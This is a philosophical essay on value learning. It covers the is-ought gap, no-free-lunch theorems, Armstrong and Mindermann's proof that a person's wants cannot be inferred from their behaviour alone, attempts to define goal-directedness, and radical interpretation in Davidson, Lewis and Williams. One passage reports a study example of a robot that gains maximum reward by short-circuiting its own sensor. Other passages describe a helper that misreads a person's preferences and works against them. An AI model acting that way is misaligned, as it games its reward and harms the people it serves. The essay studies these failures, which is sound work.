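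The first is the is-ought gap. Hume noticed that writers on morals moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The usual lesson is that facts can't establish what anyone ought to do without a premise about value. Rivelli gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from aggressive drivers in heavy traffic and comes to put speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. He argues that training a machine on ethics books does not close the gap, because the machine learns facts about what people have written. The books also contradict one another, and nothing in them settles which to follow.

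This gap is different from the one in the no-free-lunch theorems. If the phone had a record of its owner's wishes for all eight kinds of call, there would be no unseen cases and the theorems would not apply, but we could still ask whether she ought to ignore her father when he rings twice.

Rivelli's second reason is the theorems themselves. He cites the theorem for optimisation, which is about searching for the best option, although the one for supervised learning fits his argument better. To show that technical choices have ethical effects, he imagines a hospital that uses logistic regression, a statistical model, to sort incoming patients into high and low risk. The model gives each patient a probability, and the hospital decides how high it must be before staff treat the patient as urgent. A threshold of 0.80 avoids false alarms and saves money, but it misses more patients with slight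 early symptoms.

A short calculation makes the value judgement explicit. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of missing an emergency. For a patient whose probability of being an emergency is *p*, raising the alarm does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the best threshold is

$$\frac{F}{F + M}$$

A threshold of 0.80 is best only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.10.

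Rivelli is right that 0.80 encodes a value judgement, but this doesn't follow from the theorems. The hospital would have to choose a threshold even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate probabilities. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg treats choosing how to measure error as part of stating the problem, which comes before the question of how to generalise. He grants that the two are hard to separate in real systems.

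Rivelli's other point about the hospital has more to do with inductive bias. He argues that logistic regression gives too little weight to irregular combinations of symptoms, which are often crucial in elderly patients. A more flexible model might catch these cases, but its decisions would be harder to explain.

Rivelli's third reason is the gap between accepting a norm and applying it, which he calls the ought-is gap, following the bioethicist Bryan Sisk and colleagues. A hospital may accept that it should respect patients' wishes and still not know what to do when a confused patient refuses treatment. In Rivelli's view, applying a norm means taking account of the claims of everyone affected, trying something and revising it in light of the results. He concedes that this reason is the weakest of the three, because machines that learn continuously from their surroundings might partly overcome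 the gap. It also supports a different conclusion, because a patient who objects to a decision is taking part in applying the norm but isn't choosing the machine's biases.

### Does somebody have to choose the bias?

Rivelli argues that because the learner needs some bias, people must choose that bias, and that their choice is a matter of ethics. Both inferences are open to doubt.

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, uses a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that accuracy cannot favour one theory over another, and that values other than the pursuit of truth are the natural way to fill the gap. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that such values enter the internal design of learning programs, as well as the data and the use of the results. Sterkenburg replies that a bias can have a factual motive. The designers of an early network for reading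 handwritten postcodes, for example, built in the assumption that a detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in another, because they thought this was true of shapes. If a sceptic rejects every such reason, values cannot supply the missing justification either, since doing so would solve the problem of induction. Sterkenburg agrees that other considerations, such as the amount of computation required, always affect the design in practice.

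Whether this reply works for a value learner depends on whether the assumption is factual or ethical. The assumption that a woman's wishes about calls depend on who is ringing is factual, so her later behaviour can confirm or refute it. But no number of calls can test the assumption that her wishes matter more than her father's, because it is ethical.

The other part of Rivelli's step is that people must do the choosing. The theorems, however, apply to any fixed way of getting from data to conclusions, whatever its origin. Rivelli sets aside innate machine ethics as intuitively implausible, but if Quine was right that natural selection produced a child's initial sense of similarity, nobody chose it. Pretraining can also produce biases that nobody chose. Christian and colleagues traced leanings towards "love" and "freedom" to the underlying language models. Those leanings came from developers'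 choices about text and training, but it seems unlikely that anyone decided on them.

A wider learning process could also select the bias automatically. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could pick the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, and that with 99% probability the chosen model's error rate in the test would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error rate. Schurz defends a related strategy, meta-induction, in which a learner follows whichever available methods have predicted best so far. Replying to Wolpert in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz stresses that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. A phone could likewise learn from thousands of earlier owners which features of a call usually matter, and start with that knowledge when it gets a new owner.

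The theorems apply to the wider process too, because it also draws conclusions from data. It has its own bias, in the list of models it tests or in the assumption that new owners will resemble earlier ones. If we trace the bias back far enough, we reach something the learner did not learn, such as an evolved brain or the design of a network. People designed the network, so in a weak sense they always contribute to what a machine learns. Rivelli needs the stronger claim that people must deliberately choose the machine's ethical biases, and the theorems don't support that.

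The is-ought gap gives him a better argument for human oversight, though not for the claim that only people can supply a bias. The fact that evolution or pretraining produced a bias doesn't show that the bias is good. To learn what is right from human judgements, a learner needs a premise such as "people's considered judgements are good evidence of what is right". With that premise, it can learn a great deal from what people say about lying or fairness. It can't learn the premise from those same judgements, because they are evidence of what is right only if some such premise is true.

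## Can unlimited observation separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

The no-free-lunch theorems stop applying once a learner has seen every case, but a learner meant to help someone still has a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot work out what a person wants even from a full account of what the person would do in every possible situation, because people make mistakes and their behaviour doesn't show which actions were mistakes.

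### Planners and decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy, written π, as the product of two things. One is a reward function R, which gives the strength of the person's wants. The other is a planner p, the process that turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill and good sense, and also their forgetfulness, impatience and overconfidence. A planner and a reward function together form a decomposition of the policy if

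$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner knows π and has to find both p and R, so it has one equation with two unknowns.

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that even a complete record of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that can produce π will produce it from some reward function.

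Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless, as it is for a reward model's scores. Watching someone in one environment may not show what they would want in another, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in economics. A person's choices over time depend on their rewards, how much weight they give the future and what they expect to happen, and the choices alone do not determine all three. A student who goes out the night before an exam may love parties, care little about next week, or expect the exam to be easy.

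These ambiguities arise even if people choose well. If they may choose badly, observing them in more environments doesn't help, because the learner can always attribute the new behaviour to the planner, the process that turns what people want into actions.

### Cake or fruit

Suppose Ana's canteen offers cake and fruit every day, and she always takes the cake. Here are three decompositions of what she does.

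| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | Prediction | Best dessert for a helper to bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes what she wants more | Cake | Cake |
| She likes fruit and is impulsive | 0 | 1 | Takes the sweetest thing in sight | Cake | Fruit |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes what she took last time | Cake | Either |

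Asking her what she wants, or seeing what she orders a week ahead, can't by itself separate her wants from her mistakes. Suppose she orders fruit for next Tuesday and then, on Tuesday, takes cake. She may want fruit and give in to temptation, as most people would conclude, or she may want cake and order fruit because the order form makes her think about how she will look. Her complete policy already includes every advance order and every answer, and each of the three planners could be amended to reproduce all of it. Her answer to "What do you really want?" is also behaviour, and the learner can't use it without some assumption about when she answers accurately.

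The reward lost by acting on a wrong account is called regret. It equals the reward from the best possible course of action minus the reward from the chosen one. Suppose a helper picks Ana's dessert for 30 days.

| What is true of Ana | Regret if the helper always brings cake | Always fruit | Alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| She likes fruit | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

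A helper that guesses wrongly loses everything it could have gained. Alternating halves the worst case, and no other plan does better.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general result for machines whose reward signal may be faulty. One of their examples is a house robot that gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot can't rule out that standing in the shower really is good and the reward for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a learner is in the same position when it doesn't know a person's planner.

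The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 a day, and let a plan earn a total of G over n days under the reward function R. Under the reversed function, 1 − R, the same plan earns n − G. Let M be the most that any plan could earn under R, and m the least. Then:

$$\text{regret under } R = M - G$$

$$\text{regret under } 1 - R = (n - m) - (n - G) = G - m$$

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the plan, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The largest value of M − m over all R is the most regret any plan could have, so every plan's worst-case regret is at least half that value. For Ana, n = M = 30 and m = 0, which gives the 15 in the table. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the bound with a similar case of two states, where the best policy is also to alternate.

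The bound applies only to the worst case. If a helper could assign a 95% probability to Ana liking cake and 5% to her liking fruit, its expected regret from bringing cake every day would be only 1.5. But the first theorem implies that the helper cannot get those probabilities from her behaviour alone.

### Degenerate pairs

A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was to show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants, even though such a planner seems contrived.

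Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, written K, the same shortest-program measure that Goldblum and colleagues used for data. In the matching prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that is ten bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as likely. If both pairs give the same policy, they predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it never changes those odds.

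Three decompositions are very short, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. In the first, Ana wants nothing, and her planner is a copy of her policy. In the second, she wants only to do exactly what she does, and her planner is greedy, meaning that it takes whatever action brings the most immediate reward. The third reverses both parts of the second, so she hates doing what she does, and her planner always picks the action she hates most. If a helper accepted the second decomposition and chose on her behalf, it would copy her mistakes.

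The proof that these pairs are short has two steps. Any decomposition can generate the policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. A program for (p, R) therefore becomes a program for π with a short addition. A program for π, in turn, becomes a degenerate pair with another short addition, such as "copy this and set all rewards to zero". So for every decomposition (p, R), including the shortest,

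$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the two additions. The degenerate pairs are always within a few symbols of the shortest pair. This assumes a programming language that can express both steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could design a language in which the right pair has the name "0" and every other pair is enormously long, which is Goodman's problem about vocabulary again.

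They also prove that simplicity hardly distinguishes any reward function from its opposite. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the reverse of it. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the new pair is only a couple of minus signs longer. Suppose the right account of a mother is that she loves her children and looks after them fairly well. An account of almost the same length is that she wants them to suffer, and is so consistently bad at getting what she wants that she feeds and comforts them every day. A helper that accepted this account would try to hurt the children on her behalf.

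Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the first degenerate pair, because a copy of the policy runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours a person who wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow combinations of them, such as one in which Ana wants nothing on weekdays and wants only to act like herself at weekends.

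### Is the sensible account longer than it needs to be?

The results so far show that bad accounts are close to the shortest. They don't show that the sensible account, the one that fits human judgements about what is rational, is longer than the bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three informal arguments.

The first is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and it is unclear why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to imply the size of every such error, while the degenerate pairs imply either that Ana never errs or that she always errs as badly as possible. The second is that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People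 also disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any sensible pair therefore seems to contain choices that the policy does not determine. The third is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, and have not found one.

The NIPS reviewer at first called the assumption behind this step strong and unjustified, and later found the authors' explanation convincing.

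Critics have replied that the same argument would defeat Occam's razor in physics, where it works well. Physicists look for laws L and starting conditions C that together produce the history of the world E, so that L(C) = E, which has the same form as p(R) = π. Physics has degenerate pairs too. In one, the starting conditions are empty and the only law is "E happens". In another, the starting conditions contain all of E and the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest way to produce E. The three informal arguments also carry over, because the true laws are complicated, physicists have not finished finding them, and they contain information that the history lacks, such as what would have happened otherwise. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

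On this view, none of the three arguments shows what it needs to. Human error is intricate, which makes the sensible pair long, but a human brain's behaviour is intricate too, and the question is whether the pair is longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. Extra information need not add length either. The phrase "a thousand nines" is much shorter than the number it describes, though it also shows how to spell "nine". And the long search has failed in physics too, because nobody can go through every possible theory in order of length.

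The sensible pair might therefore be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If so, "Ana wants nothing and follows π" would still need a description of π, and the shortest one would be that she has certain wants and pursues them in a certain way. The shortest version of each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair, so a search from short programs to long ones would find the sensible pair first.

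One rejoinder is that rival theories in physics do no harm if they always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, but a helper has to decide whether to bring cake or fruit. The critics can answer that physicists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, and that "E happens" gives absurd answers. It implies, for example, that E would have happened even if someone had published the nuclear launch codes. But physicists can test such answers by changing the conditions and watching the result. A learner with Ana's whole policy can already predict the result of every experiment on her, and those results still don't favor one account of her over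 another.

Another rejoinder is that banning the three degenerate pairs would take only a couple of bits, but slightly altered versions would replace them, and designers who kept banning those would end up specifying the right account by hand. This is less convincing, because the learner needs no bans if the sensible pair really is the shortest. The rejoinder does show that the critics' hypothesis requires a lot, since the shortest program for a human brain may have many parts and may not divide into wants and a way of pursuing them at all.

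The sign flip is a problem even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the sensible pair is five bits shorter than its reverse, which makes the odds 32 to 1 in its favour. In most sciences, later evidence would outweigh this difference. Here no later evidence can separate the two pairs, so the odds stay the same. Those odds might be good enough for a helper, but a different programming language could easily shift the balance by more than five bits toward the reverse, and the helper would then work against the person.

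Nobody has proved or disproved that the sensible account is the shortest. Even if it is, the learner could not discover from Ana's behaviour that the shortest account of what she does is also the correct account of what she wants. It would have to assume this, so the critics' hypothesis, if true, would mean only that a very simple assumption is enough.

People may not accept that assumption, either. Suppose a man says that he cares about the poor, but gives little, gives it publicly and doesn't check whether it helps. "He wants to look generous" is a shorter explanation than "He cares about the poor", which needs a separate excuse for each failing. The shorter explanation may well be right about him. But many people who do care about something pursue it just as badly, and a learner that always preferred the shorter explanation would wrongly conclude that none of them care.

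### Alice's poker hand

The theorems are about behaviour, so a learner that can see how someone reaches a decision may do better. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. Only one of his 990 possible hands contains both, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

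Perhaps Alice wants money, works out her chances from the cards and thinks she will win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, judges his hand by his confidence and thinks she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

Suppose the learner can read the algorithm that Alice follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Although both Alices took the same action, it is clear that the first wants money and the second wants Bob.

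This works only if the learner knows what the parts of the algorithm stand for. The variables in the example have helpful names, such as one for the probability of winning, but neurons do not. If Alice were human, most people would look at what she does on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who do this are already making a great many assumptions about how humans work.

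### Attempts to define goal-directedness

Several researchers have since tried to define what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and a good definition might exclude the degenerate pairs. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better it predicts a system's behaviour than the assumption that the system chooses at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the goal of reaching the cheese scores 0.19. If it always does so, the goal scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

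Any fixed behaviour perfectly achieves a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by letting the investigator exclude the system's own actions from the things it may have goals about. This rules out the hypothesis that Ana wants only to act as she does. The hypothesis that she wants nothing also fails, because it predicts random choice and scores zero.

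However, the sign flip remains, because a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scale of this kind, where 1 means a model makes full use of its abilities and 0 means it does no better than chance, but the researchers set the task, so they know the goal in advance. When the goal is unknown, giving negative scores amounts to assuming that systems do better than chance at getting what they want.

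The measure can also pick out the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff, and enlarged the area from one square to four. The score for the agent's actual reward function fell as the task became easier, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the actual reward function did. If Ana would be happy with any pudding and takes the nearest one, which is always cake, the same method would suggest that she specifically wants cake.

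Another proposal relies on compression. It counts a system as goal-directed only if every program that serves the goal at least as well is much more complex than a description of the goal and the system's beliefs. A contrived goal that copies the behaviour is about as complex as the behaviour, so it earns almost no credit. The proponent hoped that a sufficiently goal-directed system would have a nearly unique goal, but concedes in a discussion of *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* that a conjecture of this sort is false as stated, because one can lower the value of whatever follows an action the system never takes, and its behaviour will still be the best available. For example, Ana would take the cake every day whether she found fruit almost as good or worthless, but a helper would need to know which was true on the day the cake ran out.

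A causal approach tests for adaptation instead. In the example from *agency from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones waters his lawn, and we ask whether he would water it less if somebody replaced the grass with a kind that needs less water. If he would, that is good evidence that his watering isn't a simple habit. It doesn't rule out the first degenerate pair, because a complete policy already includes how Mr Jones would treat every kind of grass, and a planner that copies the policy will adapt as he does.

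Some researchers conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. We need a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that a mouse that reliably reaches the cheese may want this piece, any piece or just an end to its hunger. They doubt that looking inside a system avoids the problem, because researchers who train a detector on examples of goal-directed systems must first decide which systems count as examples.

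Some choices of principle can still be better than others. If Alice is using the algorithm that works from the cards, then it is wrong to explain her call by saying that she wants Bob, even though a learner that saw only the call could not tell.

### From behaviour to wants

The learner lacks assumptions about when people's actions, words or feelings show what they want and when they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and regard the need for them as an instance of the is-ought gap. They add that the theorems apply to people too. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

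The link between what people want and what they do can be weaker than rationality. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would allow would be enough to reject the theory that the mother secretly wants her children to suffer. But weak links leave much of what people want undetermined. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well, and assumes only that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can then learn only which option the person likes best in each situation, not how they rank the others. If the observer makes the stronger assumption that people choose better options with higher probability, according to a specific formula, it can bound its error about the whole reward function.

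Some links are ordinary claims about psychology, such as that tired people choose worse, and a learner can test these if it has some way of recognising a bad choice. Others define what should count as a bad choice. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples. Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning because she can't wake up without it. A learner might decide that she would rather not need it, and that drinking it is a kind of mistake. She has never tried heroin, but if she did, she would be happy and would act as if she wanted more. By similar reasoning, a learner might decide that she really wants heroin and that avoiding it is her mistake. Two learners could agree about everything she would do and how coffee and heroin would affect her, but disagree about which of her choices to respect.

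## Can anyone be understood without prior judgements about them?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can infer what people want from their behaviour only if it already assumes something about people. In the 1970s, philosophers of language came to a similar conclusion by asking how anyone could begin to understand a complete stranger. German writers on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, had reached it earlier by asking how people understand old texts.

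### Solving for belief and meaning together

The philosopher Donald Davidson called the task of understanding a stranger from scratch "radical interpretation". He developed it from Quine's problem of a translator who must work out an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine concluded no translation is uniquely correct.

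Suppose an interpreter who knows no German hears a woman say "Es schneit" every time it snows. He will probably conclude that the sentence means "It is snowing", which assumes that she believes it is snowing when she says it. If she mistook snow for rain, "It is raining" would be the better translation. He can't ask her what she believes, because he wouldn't understand the answer. He could work out what her sentences mean from her beliefs, or her beliefs from what her sentences mean, but he starts without knowing either.

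He could even suppose that each of her sentences means the opposite of what it really means, and that she believes the opposite of what she really believes. "Und" would then have to mean "or". "Es schneit" would mean that it is not snowing, and she would say it in snowstorms because she mistakenly believes that it is not snowing. This account predicts the same utterances as the sensible one.

Davidson's solution is to fix one of the unknowns. The interpreter assumes that the woman's beliefs are consistent and mostly true, as far as he can judge, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence and correspondence with the world. A wrong guess about one word usually conflicts with other evidence. If he decided that "Schnee" meant grass, he would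 have to explain why Germans point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee". Once he understands most of the language, he can conclude that she is wrong about particular things.

Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that an interpreter has no alternative to charity. He later thought the word "charity" badly chosen, and it does suggest a kindness that one could withhold. A mistaken belief has to be about something, and a person needs many true beliefs about a thing before she can be wrong about it. If a girl says that whales are fish, we take her to be wrong about whales, because she also says that they are huge and live in the sea. If she said that whales have feathers and nest in hedges, we would conclude that she uses "whale" for some kind of bird.

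### Lewis adds desires

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis replied to Davidson with a larger problem, in which an interpreter has to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him, including the state of every particle in his body. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Lewis's version therefore allows evidence from inside a system, such as the internal mechanisms of an AI model. Lewis was asking which principles connect the physical facts to the facts about Karl's mind, and did not expect anyone to carry out the task.

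One of these principles, which Lewis calls rationalization, requires the interpreter to credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Another is charity, which Lewis extends to desires, so the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. The interpreter has to judge what those are by his own standards. Lewis answers the complaint that these standards are only the interpreter's opinion by asking whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

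A crude form of charity would give Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires. Lewis prefers a form that allows for the different life Karl has led. It requires a single method of learning from evidence, *M*, and a single set of basic values, *V*, that roughly fit both of them:

$$\text{beliefs} \approx M(\text{evidence}), \qquad \text{desires} \approx V(\text{beliefs})$$

Suppose Karl grew up in a village where the well made people ill, and he now refuses a glass of well water on a hot day. An interpreter who assumed that Karl also believed the water was safe might decide that Karl didn't want a drink. On the better version, Karl's evidence has taught him that wells are dangerous, and, like the interpreter, he wants to stay healthy. The approximation signs are needed because upbringing can also change a person's basic values. In Lewis's example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

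*M* is an inductive bias. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) quotes a later passage in which Lewis uses almost the same term, saying that an interpreter presumes something about the "inductive biases and basic values" a person may have. The interpreter's own inductive bias therefore includes assumptions about how other people learn.

Lewis also disagreed with Davidson's choice to start with the sentences a speaker accepts, because he thought it put too much weight on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, treating speech as one kind of behaviour among others, before interpreting his words. A value learner that followed Lewis would give Ana's statement "I'd rather have fruit" no special authority over her habit of taking cake.

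### Why coherence is not enough

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops an argument of Lewis's that an interpreter cannot manage with rationalization alone, which assumes only that Karl's beliefs and desires fit together and make sense of his actions. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes that hitting the seesaw will help.

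The deviant explanation is that Karl believes he lives in a bubble. Things behave normally within a few hundred miles of him, but not beyond that. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and he doesn't care what happens in a normal world. Hitting the seesaw is just as rational for this Karl. If the bubble is large enough to include everything he will ever perceive or affect, the same kind of explanation seems to work for all his other choices. Williams stresses that the argument depends on details of the theory of rational choice, but he finds ways to extend it when some of those details change.

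This resembles the swap in Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, which turned a man who cares about distant farm animals into one who is glad that they suffer. The bubble would be as bad for a value learner. Karl lives in a normal world, so a helper that accepted the deviant account would conclude that he doesn't care about anything that can really happen to him.

The beliefs and desires in a deviant account needn't be strange. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* discusses Richard Jeffrey's theory of choice, which both Davidson and Lewis relied on. In that theory, choices fix only the product of an outcome's probability and its desirability.

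| Outcome | Probability, account 1 | Desirability, account 1 | Probability, account 2 | Desirability, account 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job in Leeds | 40% | 3 | 30% | 4 |
| Job in York | 36% | 1 | 33% | 1.09 |
| No job | 24% | −6.5 | 37% | −4.22 |

Each outcome has the same product in both accounts (1.2, 0.36 and −1.56, allowing for rounding). Both accounts rank every outcome and every combination of outcomes in the same order, so they predict the same choices. But she thinks her most likely job is Leeds in the first account and York in the second. Other theories of choice can remove the ambiguity, but *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that they do so by demanding more than real people can satisfy or by using information the interpreter doesn't have. Leonard Savage's theory, for example, requires people to have preferences among acts that nobody could perform.

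### Williams's remedy

Williams (2020) proposes in *The Metaphysics of Representation* that the correct interpretation of someone is the one that makes them most rational, given what they perceive. This excludes the bubble only if "rational" means more than coherent. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams calls coherence "structural rationality" and adds "substantive rationality", which is responding well to good reasons. An interpreter should assume, other things being equal, that people believe and want roughly what they have reason to.

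A man can coherently have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, or not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, but he has no good reason for either attitude. Similarly, an ordinary life gives no one a reason to believe that normality stops a few hundred miles away. Assuming that people tend to have the attitudes they have reason to have also helps with Goodman's riddle, since someone who has seen 500 green emeralds has a reason to expect green ones and, on most views, no reason to expect grue ones.

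Williams also applies the idea to the word "wrong", which matters to a learner trying to find out what is right. Suppose two communities both blame people for doing what they call "wrong", but one applies the word to acts that fail to produce the most pleasure, and the other to acts that nobody could will everyone to do. Williams argues that the communities disagree with each other, which would not be so if the word meant whatever each applied it to. Someone who responds well to reasons blames people for acting wrongly, not directly for failing to maximise pleasure. So the blame makes most sense if both communities are talking about wrongness, even if one of them is badly mistaken about which acts are wrong. On this view, a value learner should treat people's use of "wrong" as evidence about a shared subject, not as a definition.

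The remedy works only if the interpreter has a theory of what people have reason to believe, want and blame. Williams admits that such theories are open to dispute. For example, some philosophers of probability would deny that a person who expects grue emeralds is responding worse to reasons than anyone else. Williams (2021), in a summary of the book, lists facts about justification as a basic ingredient in addition to the physical facts. An interpreter who knew everything about Karl's body would still need the facts about justification.

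### The planner again

In each of these problems, an interpreter has one body of evidence and two unknowns.

| Evidence | Unknowns | A bad account that fits | An assumption that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a speaker says, and when | Beliefs and meanings | Every sentence means its opposite and she is always wrong | Her beliefs are mostly true |
| What a rational man chooses, given what he perceives | Beliefs and desires | Karl believes he is in a bubble and cares only about bubbles | He believes and wants what he has reason to |
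| What a mother would do in every situation | Planner and reward function | She wants her children to suffer and always fails | People get what they want more often than chance |

Lewis and Williams were writing about the nature of thought and did not draw this parallel between their problem and preference learning. The parallel is closest between the first and third rows. In both, reversing one unknown and then reversing the other to match leaves the evidence unchanged.

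The second row goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. The bad accounts in those theorems depend on the possibility that people choose badly, but the bubble Karl chooses perfectly. Watching such a person in enough environments reveals what they want only if the learner assumes that the person knows how each environment works. If the learner has to infer beliefs as well, even a guarantee that people pursue what they want without mistakes would not be enough.

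Armstrong has drawn a narrower comparison, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In Dennett's stance, we predict something by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and assuming it will act accordingly. Chess players do this with chess computers. Armstrong's "preference stance" treats someone as having preferences without assuming that they pursue them rationally, and its purpose is to find out what they want so that we can give it to them. Accurate prediction isn't enough for that, since the degenerate accounts of Ana predict her perfectly but are no use for helping her.

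In Armstrong's view, people find the preference stance easy because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. They mostly agree about one another's preferences, so a preference feels like something they have simply noticed. The same machinery once made "Thor is angry" seem a simpler explanation of thunder than any theory of electricity. An AI system without that machinery could have all the world's video and predict human behaviour perfectly, and still conclude that humans are fully rational. Armstrong adds that this conclusion would not be wrong, because attributing preferences to someone is an interpretation, not a fact about the world.

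That last step goes beyond the theorems, which are only about behaviour. Lewis thought that common-sense principles about people define the word "want", at least roughly. On his view, a machine that concluded the mother wanted her children to suffer would have misunderstood what wanting is. This is a good reason to call its conclusion false, but it doesn't help the machine much, because somebody would still have to supply the principles.

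### Gadamer and the prejudice against prejudice

Hans-Georg Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1960) begins from a much older problem about reading. To understand a sentence in a letter, a reader needs some idea of what the whole letter is about, and she can get that only from its sentences. If the letter opens with "I hope you're satisfied", she has to guess whether the writer is being kind or bitter. She reads on with that guess in mind, and what she finds may change how she reads the opening. This problem is called the hermeneutic circle, an expression that *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) traces to lectures the classical scholar August Boeckh gave in 1809.

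Earlier writers had mostly treated the hermeneutic circle as a method for recovering what an author meant. Gadamer, following Martin Heidegger, took it to describe all understanding. A reader always brings a fore-understanding, which is a set of expectations from her language, upbringing and earlier reading. Without these expectations she could not form a first guess at the meaning, and nothing in the text could surprise her. Understanding therefore requires prejudgements, though they can also obstruct it.

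One of these expectations is very close to Davidson's charity. Gadamer held that readers begin by assuming that a text makes sense as a whole and that what it says is true. They explain the text as somebody's mistaken opinion only when this assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* mentions that Davidson's work has become a meeting point between English-language philosophy and hermeneutics, and this shared assumption is one reason to compare them.

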